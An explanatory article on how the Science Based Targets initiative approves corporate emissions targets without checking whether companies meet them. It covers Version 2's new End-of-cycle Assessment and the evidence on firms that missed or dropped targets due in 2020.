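# Validating corporate climate targets without verifying that companies meet them

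## What does validating a climate target establish?

A corporate climate target is a company's public promise to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by a stated amount before a stated year. Outsiders can rarely judge from the number alone whether the promise is demanding. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a UK charity, tries to answer that question. It writes standards for corporate emissions targets, and its subsidiary, SBTi Services, checks companies' proposed targets against them and approves the ones that conform. The SBTi calls this approval validation. For its first decade, it did not check whether individual companies met their approved targets.

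The SBTi began in 2015 to make science-based target setting a standard corporate practice, according to ESG Today's *SBTi Passes 10,000 Companies with Validated Science-Based Climate Targets*. Five organisations helped it grow: CDP (a non-profit that runs an environmental disclosure system), the United Nations Global Compact, the We Mean Business Coalition, the World Resources Institute and WWF. Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *SBT参加企業* (2026) lists 12 companies with validated targets at the end of March 2016, 642 in March 2021 and 10,494 in March 2026. The total had passed 11,000 by June 2026, and by mid-October SBTi's *Target dashboard* listed 12,162, plus 2,163 companies that had only committed to setting a target.

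Most of these companies are small and medium-sized enterprises or financial institutions, not big industrial emitters. SBTi's *Trend Tracker 2025* (2026) classes 4,299 of the 9,764 companies with validated targets at the end of 2025 as "corporates". But the group includes some very large companies. When the count reached 10,000 in January 2026, SBTi (2026) reported that the group made up more than 40% of global market capitalisation.

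### The parts of a target

A corporate climate target usually states a percentage cut, the emissions it covers, the base year against which the cut is measured, and the target year by which it is due. For example, SBTi's *Target Dashboard* lists a commitment by a small firm, 10 to 2 Consulting, LLC, to cut its scope 1 and scope 2 emissions 42% by 2030 from a 2022 base year. If the firm emitted 100 tonnes in 2022, it can emit up to 58 tonnes in 2030 and still meet the target. The target doesn't set emissions for the years in between, so two companies with the same target can release quite different totals over the period, depending on whether they cut early or late.

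The choice of base year affects how much a company still has to cut. Suppose a company emitted 120 tonnes in 2019 and 100 in 2022. A 42% cut from 2019 would bring it to about 70 tonnes, only 30% below its 2022 level.

The scopes come from the GHG Protocol, the accounting standard that the SBTi builds on. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as its boilers, kilns and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity, heat, steam and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in the value chain, in fifteen categories from purchased goods and business travel to the use of the products the company sells. A carmaker's scope 3 includes the exhaust from the cars it has sold. The same tonne can appear in several companies' accounts, because a steelmaker's scope 1 emissions are also part of the scope 3 of a carmaker that buys its steel. 10 to 2 Consulting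 promises to measure and reduce its scope 3 emissions but gives no figure, so a reduction of a single tonne would satisfy the wording.

Not every validated target limits a company's total emissions. An intensity target limits emissions per unit of output, so a growing company can meet it while its total emissions rise. SBTi's *Corporate Near-Term Criteria Version 5.2* (2024) acknowledges this in its version history for scope 3 intensity targets. An engagement target commits a company to getting a share of its suppliers or customers to set targets, and the company can meet it before any of them has cut emissions. A net-zero target requires much more. Under SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 1.3.1*, a company has to cut its emissions by more than 90% and counterbalance the remainder with permanent carbon removal and storage. In October 2026, 2,846 companies had validated net-zero targets.

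### What a validator examines

SBTi's *What's new* (2025) describes the changes from the 2024 near-term criteria to those in use during 2026 as minor. A validator first checks the target's wording, then its coverage. The target must cover at least 95% of scope 1 and 2 emissions, and if scope 3 makes up 40% or more of the company's total, the company also needs targets covering at least 67% of scope 3. The base year must be 2015 or later, and an emission-reduction target must fall due between five and ten years after the company submits it. The validator then compares the rate of reduction with a climate pathway, a modelled schedule of falling emissions that is consistent with a given temperature limit. The limit is 1.5°C of warming above pre-industrial levels for scopes 1 and 2, and the looser "well below 2°C" for scope 3. The validator also checks the pace still required from the most recent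 year, so that a company cannot pass on old reductions alone, which addresses the 2019 problem above. Carbon credits do not count towards a near-term target.

None of these tests assesses how likely the company is to meet its target. This remains true under SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026), a full rewrite of the rules published in June 2026. Version 2 does require a transition plan setting out how the company will reach its targets. The validator confirms that the plan exists and contains the required elements, but SBTi states that this is not an assessment of the plan's quality or feasibility. SBTi also tells companies that validation will show investors and customers that their goals are "robust and credible". The criteria support this only in the sense that the goal is steep enough and covers enough, though a reader could easily take "credible" to mean "likely to happen".

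### Validating, verifying and assessing progress

People often confuse validation, verification and progress, partly because of the terms themselves. SBTi's *Key Terms*, which borrows from the international standards body ISO, defines validation as confirmation of "plausibility for a specific intended use" and verification as confirmation that a fact or data point is true. Progress is how far a company has advanced towards its target. For example, a hypothetical manufacturer reports 100,000 tonnes of scope 1 and 2 emissions in 2022 and promises a 42% cut by 2030.

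Validation can take place as soon as the company has written down its target. It shows that a 42% cut by 2030 would be fast enough to meet the pathway, but not that the company really emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2022 or has replaced any furnaces since.

An outsider verifies an emissions inventory by checking fuel invoices, meter readings and conversion factors, and might confirm that the company emitted 81,000 tonnes in 2026. This doesn't establish whether 81,000 tonnes is a good result, because an accurate inventory can record rising emissions.

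An assessment of progress compares the manufacturer's emissions with the path to its target. A straight line from 100,000 tonnes in 2022 to 58,000 in 2030 passes through 79,000 in 2026, so the manufacturer is slightly behind. The comparison is only as reliable as the two inventories it uses. It also doesn't show why emissions fell, since a slump in orders lowers them just as new equipment does. Being on schedule also means little if the target was weak.

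When the SBTi approves a target, it does only the first of these. Its *Standard & system overview* (2026) states that neither the SBTi nor any validation body it recognises independently verifies the emissions data that companies provide. The company and any outside firm it hires remain responsible for the data's accuracy. A validated target can therefore rest on a base-year figure that no outsider has tested, and any error in that figure carries over into the target. If the manufacturer had really emitted 90,000 tonnes in 2022, its ceiling of 58,000 tonnes would be a cut of about 36%, rather than the 42% the validator approved.

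The outside firm provides assurance, an independent practitioner's formal conclusion on reported information, at one of two levels. For limited assurance, the practitioner mostly questions staff and looks for inconsistent figures, then concludes that nothing has come to light to suggest a material error. For reasonable assurance, the level used in audits of financial accounts, the practitioner also tests records and internal controls in some depth and states positively that the figures are fairly presented. A limited engagement should catch a company whose reported emissions fell by a third while its fuel purchases held steady, but it could well miss a faulty meter at one plant. Following ISO, SBTi defines limited assurance as a deliberately reduced level of assurance on historical data. Assurance on an emissions inventory, at either level, cannot confirm a company's emissions in future years.

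Version 2 will require large companies everywhere, and medium-sized ones in high-income countries, to get at least limited assurance of their base-year data. Version 1 is less strict and remains open to new targets until the end of January 2028. SBTi's *The Corporate Net-Zero Standard* lists Version 1's data assurance requirements among the "flexibilities" that companies may find attractive.

The word "assurance" can mislead, because the SBTi also uses "SBTi assurance" to mean that a validation body has assessed a company and found that it meets the SBTi's criteria. A target can therefore have "SBTi assurance" even if nobody has checked the emissions figures behind it.

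### Adequacy and adherence

Adequacy is whether a commitment, if kept, would be enough for its stated purpose. Adherence is whether the party that made the commitment keeps it. Establishing one does not establish the other, because both adequate and inadequate commitments can be kept or broken. The companies in the table are invented, and each faces a pathway that calls for a 42% emissions cut by 2030.

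| | Kept | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Adequate target** | A brewery promises 42% and cuts 43%. | A cement maker promises 42% and cuts 30%. |
| **Weak target** | A retailer promises 10% and cuts 12%. | A haulier promises 10% and cuts 4%. |

Validation shows an observer which row a company is in, but not which column. On the day of approval, the brewery and the cement maker look identical, and so would a third company that promised 42% and then did nothing.

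Checking only whether companies meet their targets would mislead in a different way. The cement maker missed its target while the retailer met its own, yet the cement maker's percentage cut in emissions was two and a half times as large. Ranking companies by whether they met their targets would put the retailer ahead and encourage companies to set easy targets. This is the best argument for having someone judge whether targets are adequate, and it holds even if they never check the results.

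A validator can assess a target's adequacy in advance by comparing the target document with an emissions pathway. But assessing adherence requires reliable emissions inventories for both the base year and the target year, so a final answer isn't possible until the target year has passed.

The table makes adequacy look more solid than it is. "Adequate" means consistent with the SBTi's reference pathway at the time of approval. Climate models produce pathways for the world or for a sector, and someone has to decide how much of the effort falls to an individual company, such as a brewery. Under the SBTi criteria, companies without a sector pathway of their own follow a cross-sector pathway for absolute emissions, while some sectors can use intensity pathways instead. These conventions are reasonable, but a different way of dividing the effort could move a company from one row of the table to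 the other. SBTi also cautions in Version 2 that alignment with a pathway does not guarantee that one company's targets will be sufficient to bring about net zero in its sector or the economy, because that depends on much that no single company controls.

### Why the scheme began with targets

*Draft Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2 Explained* (2025), an SBTi blog post from March, explains that the SBTi's first net-zero standard concentrated on target setting because companies had no consistent approach to setting science-based net-zero targets when it appeared in 2021. This explanation covers the 2021 standard, not the SBTi's founding six years earlier, but Francesco Starace, the SBTi's chair, describes the founding in similar terms in his foreword to Version 2. He writes that the original challenge was to help companies commit to cuts in line with climate science, and that for the first decade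 the SBTi's role was mainly to set criteria and validate targets against them. It makes sense to start with targets, because until somebody has defined what counts as a good one, a check on delivery can only confirm that companies did whatever they had chosen to promise.

There was also little to check. When the first net-zero standard came out in October 2021, between 12 and 40 companies had held a validated target for five years, judging by annual counts from Japan's Ministry of the Environment. Even in March 2026 the number was at most 642, about 6% of all companies with validated targets. If earlier rules set a minimum similar to the five years in the 2024 criteria, the great majority of emission-reduction targets could not yet have come due.

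That explains the lack of final verdicts better than the lack of interim ones. Companies with validated targets were already supposed to publish their emissions every year, so someone could have compared those figures with a straight line to the target long before the target year. SBTi conceded in the same post that its standard contained no clear guidelines for assessing progress, and the draft it was presenting proposed formulas for doing so. Looking back on the first ten years in June 2026, Starace said that the hardest part was delivering on commitments, not making them.

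## What does the Science Based Targets initiative check after approval?

Once the SBTi has approved a target under Version 1 of its rules, it checks very little. The company has to publish its emissions and progress every year and review the target every five years. Version 2 adds a formal assessment at the end of each target period. But the first full cycles end in the early 2030s, and the SBTi does not appear to have published its rule on how much progress is enough.

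A hypothetical German manufacturer emits 1,000,000 tonnes from its own sites in its base year. The SBTi approves its target of cutting those emissions by 21%, to 790,000 tonnes, in five years. Five years later, the manufacturer reports 890,000 tonnes. It has cut 110,000 of the 210,000 tonnes it promised, or 52%.

### Annual reports and five-yearly reviews under Version 1

Version 1 required companies to report every year, but SBTi's *Basis for Conclusions Report* (2026), which explains the choices behind Version 2, confirms that there was no standard way to assess their progress. Version 2 expands the annual reporting requirement and adds an assessment at the end of the target period, according to SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026).

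Without a set method, the manufacturer could accurately say that it has cut its emissions by 11%, that it has delivered 52% of the cut it promised, or that it is emitting 13% more than its target allows. Under Version 1, it could put the 11% at the top of its sustainability report and leave readers to look up the target and calculate the shortfall.

The five-yearly review mostly repeats the original validation rather than checking progress. According to SBTi's *Introducing the Corporate Net-Zero Standard* (2026), a set of webinar slides, companies with targets approved under any version so far have to review them every five years and, if necessary, update them through a validation process. According to Zevero, a carbon-accounting software company, a company can keep its existing targets if they still meet the applicable criteria; otherwise, it has to set new ones. A company can also avoid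 the review by submitting a complete set of new targets first. A company close to its target year can instead ask for a waiver and set new targets based on that year.

So the review checks again whether the target is adequate, using criteria that may have become stricter since the first check. A company with an old and fairly weak target might have to promise a steeper cut in emissions. But according to Zevero, a company whose target still meets the criteria could pass even if its emissions were far above the path to that target.

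Version 1 does consider recent emissions in its criterion on progress to date. SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard* (2023) required a company submitting a target in 2023 to supply an emissions inventory from 2021 or 2022. The validator uses this inventory to check the remaining pace of cuts, so that a company can't pass on old reductions alone. This test can't catch a company that has fallen behind, because such a company has more to cut in less time and so passes more easily. Suppose a company promised a 42% cut over ten years from 1,000,000 tonnes and is at 890,000 after five. It has 310,000 tonnes left to cut, or 62,000 a year, while a company on schedule would have to cut only 42,000 a year.

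The SBTi's own description of the old system includes no specific consequence for missing a target. A fixed penalty seems unlikely, since the SBTi had no standard measure of progress. A company also did not formally have to set a new target when the old one ran out, although the five-yearly review still applied to it. The manufacturer would publish its 890,000 tonnes and could then set a new target or stop.

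The SBTi also published progress reports on its companies as a group. These can show whether total emissions are falling, but not whether each company is reducing its own. If one large utility closes a coal plant, the fall in its emissions can outweigh increases at dozens of smaller companies. By 2023 the SBTi had announced a project on measurement, reporting and verification, but it introduced company-by-company assessment only with Version 2.

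### Category A and Category B

Under Version 2, how much outside checking a company needs depends on its size and where its ultimate parent is incorporated. A company in any country belongs to Category A if it has a net turnover of at least €450 million or at least 1,000 full-time staff. A company in a high-income country also qualifies if its scope 1 and 2 emissions reach 10,000 tonnes a year, or if it meets at least two of these thresholds: a balance sheet of €25 million, a turnover of €50 million, and 250 full-time staff. All other companies belong to Category B. SBTi applies the thresholds to the whole corporate group, and a company keeps its category for the full five-year cycle.

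Category A companies must obtain at least limited assurance (the lighter of the two levels) for the data behind their progress assessments. The SBTi only recommends this for Category B companies. SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0 Criteria For Category B companies* (2026) confirms that these companies can ignore the sub-criteria written for Category A.

SBTi says it made this concession after companies raised concerns about the cost of assurance and the supply of qualified auditors. The concession seems sensible for a small bakery chain, but it also covers some large emitters, because the emissions threshold applies only in high-income countries. The German manufacturer is in Category A on its emissions alone. An independent cement maker in India with 900 staff, a turnover of €300 million and emissions of two million tonnes would be in Category B. It could complete its whole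 target cycle without an outsider checking its figures, though it emits twice as much as the manufacturer did in its base year.

### What a company reports each year

Criterion C36 of SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0 Criteria* (2026) covers annual tracking. It applies to both categories from the first reporting cycle after validation. Each year, a company publishes its scope 1 and 2 emissions and its progress against each target separately. It also describes what it has done to cut emissions, what obstacles it has faced, and how it is dealing with them.

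Reporting on each target separately is an improvement, because a company can no longer use good results from its suppliers to hide a missed target for its factories. But C36 has gaps. SBTi recommends but does not require an annual scope 3 inventory, so for many companies the largest part of their footprint may go unreported between the start and the end of the cycle. C36 also requires companies to disclose whether a third party has assured their data, but not to get that assurance every year. A Category A company needs assurance only for its base-year figures and its final progress assessment, so the data it reports in between can go unassured.

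SBTi staff also do not have to read these reports as they come out. Companies publish them through their own channels, and C36 is one of the criteria that a validation body assesses only at the end of the cycle. If the manufacturer stopped reporting in its second year, journalists or investors might notice, but the SBTi's formal process would not detect it for another three or four years.

Version 2 also adds some oversight inside the company by making the board, or its equivalent, accountable for the targets and for overseeing delivery. The law firm Slaughter and May's *SBTi Corporate Net Zero Standard Version 2.0 published* describes this as a new layer of accountability compared with the previous standard. The board therefore has a duty to ask why emissions are above the target path, although it also approved the budget.

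### The End-of-cycle Assessment

The new check is the End-of-cycle Assessment (criterion C37). A company must complete it within 12 months of the end of its target period. For the manufacturer, it would go roughly as follows.

1. The manufacturer compiles an inventory of its scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions for the target year and calculates the change since the base year. It works out its progress on each target using SBTi methods, and separately lists any actions that its inventory does not reflect.
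2. Because it is in Category A, it hires an independent practitioner to give at least limited assurance on the data and calculations.
3. It explains any material barriers that held it back and what it is doing about them.
4. It submits all this to a validation body that the SBTi recognises, which checks whether the submission meets the criteria.
5. It publishes the results in its next reporting cycle, and it has to let the SBTi display the relevant information on its public dashboard within six months of the assessment.

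The dashboard may be the most useful part. Today, a customer or lender who wants to know how a company is doing against its target has to find the company's sustainability reports and compare them with the approved wording. A standard entry for every company would make that much easier, and would make it harder for a company to quietly drop a missed target. C37 does not list what the dashboard will show, so its usefulness depends on which information the SBTi considers relevant.

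As with the original validation, neither the SBTi nor the validation body verifies the company's emissions data itself. The process requires no outside check that would be likely to catch a Category B company understating its target-year emissions.

The assessment has some force because a company must resolve any material failure to meet the criteria before it can get new targets approved. A company that never reported its progress, or never obtained the required assurance, would have to correct that first. But these failures are procedural. C37 requires companies to calculate, report and explain their progress but sets no minimum level of progress, so the manufacturer could meet every part of it at 52%, as could a company at 5%.

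In the second public draft, from November 2025, the assessment was called a "Performance Assessment". SBTi says it changed the name because it would have overstated the validation body's role, since the company assesses its own progress and an outsider then assures the result. It also replaced "performance" with "progress" more widely, partly because "performance" can imply a definitive judgement on achievement or compliance. The suggestion came from its internal quality review, an external legal review and its Technical Council, the independent body that approves its standards.

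### Progress can mean more than falling emissions

SBTi says it also changed the wording because Version 2 lets companies count towards their targets some actions that don't lower the emissions in their own inventory. This affects what a figure like 52% would mean.

SBTi's *Reporting & Assessing Target Progress* (2026) counts three levels of action when it assesses progress, provided that the company has followed the required order and met the integrity rules. Companies have to start with direct measures, such as replacing a gas boiler. When they have exhausted the feasible ones, they can act within a system they share with others. For example, a factory on a public gas grid might buy certificates for biomethane that someone else feeds into the grid. If structural constraints block that too, companies can support cuts elsewhere in the same sector.

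Suppose the manufacturer bought eligible biomethane certificates equivalent to 60,000 tonnes. Its physical inventory would still be 890,000 tonnes, a cut of 110,000. But if the certificates counted in full, it could report progress of 170,000 tonnes out of 210,000, or 81%. The exact figure would depend on SBTi's methods.

SBTi requires companies to report such actions separately from the physical inventory, and lets them claim an emissions reduction only for changes in the inventory itself. The manufacturer could claim that its emissions fell by 11% and that its certificates contributed to decarbonising the gas system. A careful reader can tell these claims apart, but anyone who relies on a single progress percentage, on the dashboard or in an advertisement, should check what it includes.

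### Best efforts

Version 2 is also more explicit about what a target commits a company to. Companies pursue their targets on a best-efforts basis. SBTi expects them to take all relevant actions within their control or influence, but does not bind them to meet the targets. A company that misses its targets may still set new ones if it has used the means available to it and taken credible action to overcome barriers.

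Starace, the SBTi's chair, defends this approach in his foreword to SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard* (2026). He writes that companies set targets in good faith and then ran into supply chains they could not fully control, technologies not yet available at scale, and investment cycles that did not match their target periods. His argument is strong for scope 3 emissions, where a carmaker's result depends partly on how far its customers drive and how quickly their countries clean up their electricity. It is weaker for scope 1 because the manufacturer owns its furnaces and decides when to replace them, though a grid operator might take years to connect electric ones.

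Another defence is that flexibility leads companies to aim higher. Business Chief's *SBTi Launches New Corporate Net Zero Standard* reports that the approach is meant to encourage ambitious targets over conservative planning, and that an SBTi spokesperson denied that it lowers the bar. This argument has some merit, but the usual worry that strict penalties make companies promise less applies only partly here, because a validator already rejects targets that are too weak for the pathway. A company facing a penalty for missing its target could still stay out of the scheme or choose whichever permitted type of target looked easiest to hit, and Version 2 offers more types than Version 1 did. NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net Zero Standard v2.0* considers the framework more mature overall but warns that this flexibility may make companies' targets harder to compare.

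A best-efforts rule is hard to apply because somebody has to judge the effort. Suppose two versions of the manufacturer both emit 890,000 tonnes. One ordered electric furnaces in its first year, but the grid operator connected them three years late. The other put off the order because gas was cheap. Both could truthfully report that the cost and availability of electricity held them back. Telling them apart would be harder than comparing two emissions totals, because it would take evidence about when each company placed its orders, what it spent and what alternatives it had.

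Version 2 doesn't yet set out how a validation body would do this. The compulsory assurance covers the data and calculations behind the progress assessment. As worded, it need not cover the company's explanation of why it fell short. SBTi specifies that structural constraints don't change the progress assessment and may affect only how a company describes its progress in public. So 52% would still be a shortfall despite the late grid connection, but the delay could help show that the company had made its best efforts and should be able to continue.

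### The missing minimum

SBTi plans to introduce minimum progress criteria for companies that want new targets after their first cycle under Version 2. It has left these criteria to a separate document, the SBTi Assurance Manual. According to SBTi's *Executive Summary* (2026), the criteria, commercial incentives and regular scrutiny of progress reports are meant to ensure that companies make their best efforts.

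The manual was not ready when the standard came out. SBTi's webinar slides of 14 July 2026 call it "forthcoming", and the online version of the standard still referred to it in the future tense in late October. As of early December, it does not appear to have been published. SBTi has promised to publish the detailed documents for its assurance model before Version 2 takes effect on 1 February 2027, so the manual may well appear within the next two months. SBTi's list of the evidence that companies will have to supply, *Preliminary Minimum Evidence Required for Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026), is an initial draft.

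The delay has little immediate effect, because no company will need to meet the minimum for some years. But how much the End-of-cycle Assessment matters will depend on the manual. The manufacturer will need further justification to renew its targets if the minimum is 80% of the promised cut, but will pass easily if it is 40%. If the manual relies on a general description of credible action, the outcome will depend largely on how strictly each validation body interprets it.

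The SBTi also has to decide how the minimum will apply when a company renews early. To avoid gaps between targets, companies can submit new ones from 24 months before the current period ends until 12 months after it. The manufacturer could apply three years into its five-year period. If its emissions fell in a straight line, it would have cut 66,000 tonnes by then, while the path to its target required 126,000. A validation body could test those interim figures. If it waited for the final figures, it would approve the new targets before it knew the results of the old ones.

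### What the drafts proposed

SBTi considered several stronger ideas before settling on the final text. Its first public draft, in March 2025, proposed an initial validation, a later renewal validation and a performance assessment after the target period, and it included formulas for calculating progress. In the consultation on that draft, 70% of respondents said it would be feasible to complete the assessment and submit new targets within 12 months. The final version merges the two validations into one and keeps the assessment at the end, and companies are to use SBTi methods for it.

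The March draft would also have required companies that fell short on scope 1 to buy permanent carbon removals. Most respondents preferred to deal with shortfalls through tougher targets in the next cycle. When SBTi asked again in November, industry generally wanted flexibility, while civil society groups strongly opposed the use of removals because companies might buy them instead of cutting their own emissions. The final version recommends removals after a missed target, but they don't count as progress. The draft's stricter-looking rule was not clearly better, since companies could easily come to treat buying removals as the price of ignoring a target.

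SBTi also explored spot checks in the November draft, but they are not a stage of the final assurance model. The external legal review of that draft raised the concern that, without clear transparency requirements, companies could repeatedly underperform and still benefit from the scheme, which created a risk of greenwashing. SBTi responded by requiring companies to disclose their barriers and by promising the minimum progress criteria. The final standard includes the disclosure rule.

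Industry sent in 75% of the survey responses on each of the two drafts, while civil society sent 10% on the first and 8% on the second. Civil society and public bodies strongly favoured disclosing the outside factors that a target depends on, for example, while industry was more cautious. Industry did not necessarily get its way on every point, and some of its objections were practical ones that a standard-setter should take seriously.

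The final standard includes an explicit progress condition only for a voluntary scheme. Companies can earn recognition on the dashboard for funding climate action outside their own value chains, at levels that start at 1% of their ongoing emissions. To qualify in a later cycle, a company with Version 2 targets must demonstrate "substantial progress" towards them, which means progress consistent with each target's expected trajectory and credible action to implement the target. The November draft had set the threshold at 90% of every target. SBTi removed the number because it found a single benchmark hard to apply to many kinds of targets and actions.

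The manufacturer's 52% would have failed the 90% test. The manufacturer would probably fail the new test too, because its emissions of 890,000 tonnes are well above a trajectory that ends at 790,000. SBTi therefore has at least a rough standard for good progress. For now, companies must meet it to earn an optional badge, but not to renew the targets that the badge is supposed to complement.

### What would happen to the manufacturer?

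Under Version 1, the manufacturer publishes its emissions and can decide how prominently to mention that it missed its target. Its five-yearly review is due around its target year, so it may be able to skip the review and set new targets based on that year's emissions. If it does, the validator will judge whether the new targets are ambitious enough, but the SBTi has no set procedure for recording that the company achieved 52% of its old target.

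Under Version 2, the manufacturer has to calculate its progress, get limited assurance of the figures, explain the shortfall and submit everything for assessment. The public should then be able to find the relevant results on the dashboard. To continue in the scheme, the manufacturer will have to show that it made its best efforts and meet whatever minimum the Assurance Manual contains. By implication, a company that fails the minimum cannot validate new targets and will drop out when its old ones expire, but SBTi has not stated this in the standard.

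If the manufacturer does continue, it will have to make larger cuts in the next cycle because, as SBTi points out, the required cuts rise with emissions in the target year. The table compares the manufacturer with an otherwise identical company that hit its first target, assuming that the first target year is 2032 and that emissions must then fall in a straight line to 100,000 tonnes in 2050.

| | Hit the first target | Delivered 52% |
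|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2032 | 790,000 tonnes | 890,000 tonnes |
| Required cut per year to 2050 | about 38,300 tonnes | about 43,900 tonnes |
| Ceiling for 2037 | about 598,000 tonnes | about 671,000 tonnes |
| Cut from 2032 to 2037 | 24.3% | 24.7% |

The manufacturer has to cut about 5,600 tonnes more each year, which is a burden. But its new percentage target looks almost the same as the other company's because it starts from a higher base. Its new ceiling for 2037 is also about 73,000 tonnes higher.

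The steeper path also does not make up for the extra emissions. If both companies' emissions fell in straight lines, the manufacturer released 300,000 tonnes more than the other company during the first five years. Even if it then met every later target, it would release about 850,000 tonnes more by 2050. The total, which is what matters for the climate, is about 1,150,000 tonnes, more than the manufacturer's entire base-year emissions.

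One option in the March 2025 draft would have addressed this. It adjusted a company's target for its past emissions, so that the company stayed within a fixed carbon budget. Respondents preferred the simpler straight-line method by 47% to 31%, and many considered the budget method too complex and its data requirements unrealistic. SBTi's analysis also found that using a recent base year brought the two methods much closer in ambition. SBTi kept the idea of a budget only in an optional method for companies with long-lived plants and equipment.

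### When the new checks begin

SBTi will start validating targets under Version 2 in early 2027. A five-year target approved that year would run until about 2032. If the target period ended in December 2032, the company would have until December 2033 to complete its End-of-cycle Assessment, and the results might not reach the dashboard until mid-2034. The minimum progress criteria could matter sooner, from about the end of 2030, if companies renew early.

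Companies can still submit targets under Version 1.3.1, the current edition, until 31 January 2028, according to SBTi's list of changes. Its executive summary gives the deadline only as the end of 2027. Targets that SBTi has already approved will remain valid after the deadline. Because Version 1 allows target dates up to ten years after submission, some of its targets could run into the late 2030s, although the five-yearly review will require companies to update any that no longer meet the criteria.

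SBTi encourages companies that have been planning under Version 1 to proceed under it. SBTi's *Continuing Use of Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 1.3.1* (2026) promises them access to many of the new features. The executive summary lists progress assessment as one of the available features but does not call it compulsory.

SBTi recommends that companies with targets due in 2030 set their next ones under Version 2 from 2028. Many of the largest companies in the scheme may do this, but they will not have to meet the minimum progress criteria, which apply only to companies that have already completed a cycle under Version 2. A company that delivers half of its 2030 target, or none of it, can therefore set its next target from its latest emissions.

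## Do companies meet the climate targets they set?

Many companies meet their targets, but no one can give a single reliable success rate. The first large group of corporate emissions targets fell due in 2020, and between 61% and 92% of the companies involved met theirs. The range is wide because almost a third never reported a result. Most SBTi-approved targets are not due yet, so researchers have mainly estimated whether companies are on schedule. Those estimates depend heavily on how companies count renewable electricity.

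### The targets that ended in 2020

The figures for 2020 come from *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), which uses data from CDP. Every year, CDP asks companies whether they have an emissions target and how much of it they have completed.

The study included only targets that covered scope 1 or scope 2, included more than 80% of the base-year emissions in that scope, and ran for more than three years. This left 1,041 companies, whose scope 1 emissions in 2020 came to 2.5 billion tonnes, about 5% of the world's total. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

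The researchers then checked each company's last report to CDP on its target. They counted the target as achieved if the company reported completing 100% of the cut or marked the target as achieved. They counted it as failed if the company was still reporting on it in 2021 but had fallen short, and as "disappeared" if the company had stopped reporting on it before 2021 without having met it. By these rules, 633 companies achieved their targets, 88 failed and 320 had targets that disappeared.

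Some of the rules favour the companies. A company with one achieved target and one vanished target counts as a success, and so does a company that reached its target early, even if its emissions later rose. The researchers also left out companies that stopped reporting to CDP altogether, because most had probably merged or gone through a similar event. But a company with several targets counts as a failure if it missed any of them.

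The companies also reported for themselves whether they had met their targets. As a partial check, an earlier version of the paper, *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2023), compared the emissions cuts that companies attributed to real measures, such as energy efficiency and renewable energy. These cuts were about three percentage points smaller at the companies labelled as failed than at those labelled as successful. This suggests that the labels reflect some real difference in performance, although the companies supplied these figures too.

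Jiang and colleagues do not say how many of the 1,041 companies had SBTi approval for their 2020 targets, but the share was probably small. Giesekam, Norman and colleagues (2021), in *Science-Based Targets*, counted only 92 companies with any approved target at the end of February 2018, and few companies would have sought approval after that for a target due in 2020. Jiang and colleagues' results therefore describe corporate climate targets in general, most of which no outsider had assessed for adequacy.

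### What the missing results do to the success rate

The success rate depends mostly on what one assumes about the 320 companies whose targets vanished.

| Assumption about the 320 companies | Successes | Companies counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them failed | 633 | 1,041 | 61% |
| All of them succeeded | 953 | 1,041 | 92% |
| Leave them out | 633 | 721 | 88% |
| 37% of them succeeded | about 751 | 1,041 | 72% |

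Leaving out the companies that reported no result assumes that they met their targets as often as the companies that reported one, which is probably untrue. For those with absolute targets, the researchers could compare the emissions reported for 2020 with the level the target allowed, and they found that 63% would have missed. This test covered 117 companies, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*.

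The last row of the table applies that result to all 320 companies. The resulting 72% is probably the best single guess, but it is rough. Some of the other 203 companies had intensity targets, which the researchers could not check without knowing each company's output, and those targets may have been met at a different rate.

A vanished target is not always a broken promise. An opinion article by NewClimate Institute on the same research groups together the 400 or so companies that missed or abandoned their 2020 targets. One of them is Hyundai Motor, which told CDP in 2018 that it had moved its target year to 2030 and 2050 to match the South Korean government's targets and the Paris Agreement. If the new target was at least as demanding, "abandoned" is a harsh word. As a group, companies whose targets vanished cut their emissions about as much as companies that met theirs. But they had been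 behind schedule more often in earlier years, which suggests that some dropped targets they expected to miss. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% of them happened in 2020.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of industries. About 39% of energy companies had targets that disappeared, the highest share of any sector. The energy sector's share of reported successes was also low, and only the materials sector's was similar. Yet only two energy companies reported a failure, so the sector would look very reliable if judged by admitted failures alone.

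Companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure reported success less often, mainly because more of their targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that closer scrutiny may make it less damaging for a company to drop a target than to miss it, or that companies in other countries may be claiming successes that a proper check would not confirm. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for whether disclosure rules work.

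### Finnair's missing result

Finnair, Finland's national airline, set a target that later disappeared. In 2017 it announced that it would cut its carbon intensity by 17% between 2013 and 2020. By 2019, according to the earlier version of the paper by Jiang and colleagues, it had achieved 54% of that cut, a reduction of about 9%. With six of the seven years gone, steady progress would have achieved 86% of the cut.

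In its sustainability report for 2019, Finnair called the target "ambitious" and estimated that it would be "unreachable during the coming year". But it did not report the outcome for 2020. By then, according to Columbia News Service, it had set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

The next year's report contained two more ambitious targets but no result for the old one. The new targets may have been better for the climate than a 17% improvement in intensity, but an investor deciding whether to believe them would have wanted to know how the company had done on the old one. The SBTi's End-of-cycle Assessment is meant to provide that information.

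### Who notices a missed target?

Hardly anyone noticed that 88 companies had missed their targets. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of them, and just 26 of those reports acknowledged the shortfall. Only 16 used plain words such as "failed" or "missed". Readers of the others would have had to find the original target and make the comparison themselves. None of the 88 companies issued a press release about missing its target, while 12 of the successful companies announced that they had met theirs.

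The press reported little about the failed or vanished targets. A search of headlines in two news databases found coverage of three failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear, and none of the vanished targets. The search used English keywords and covered only headlines, so it probably missed some local reporting, but it did find stories about 48 of the companies that met their targets.

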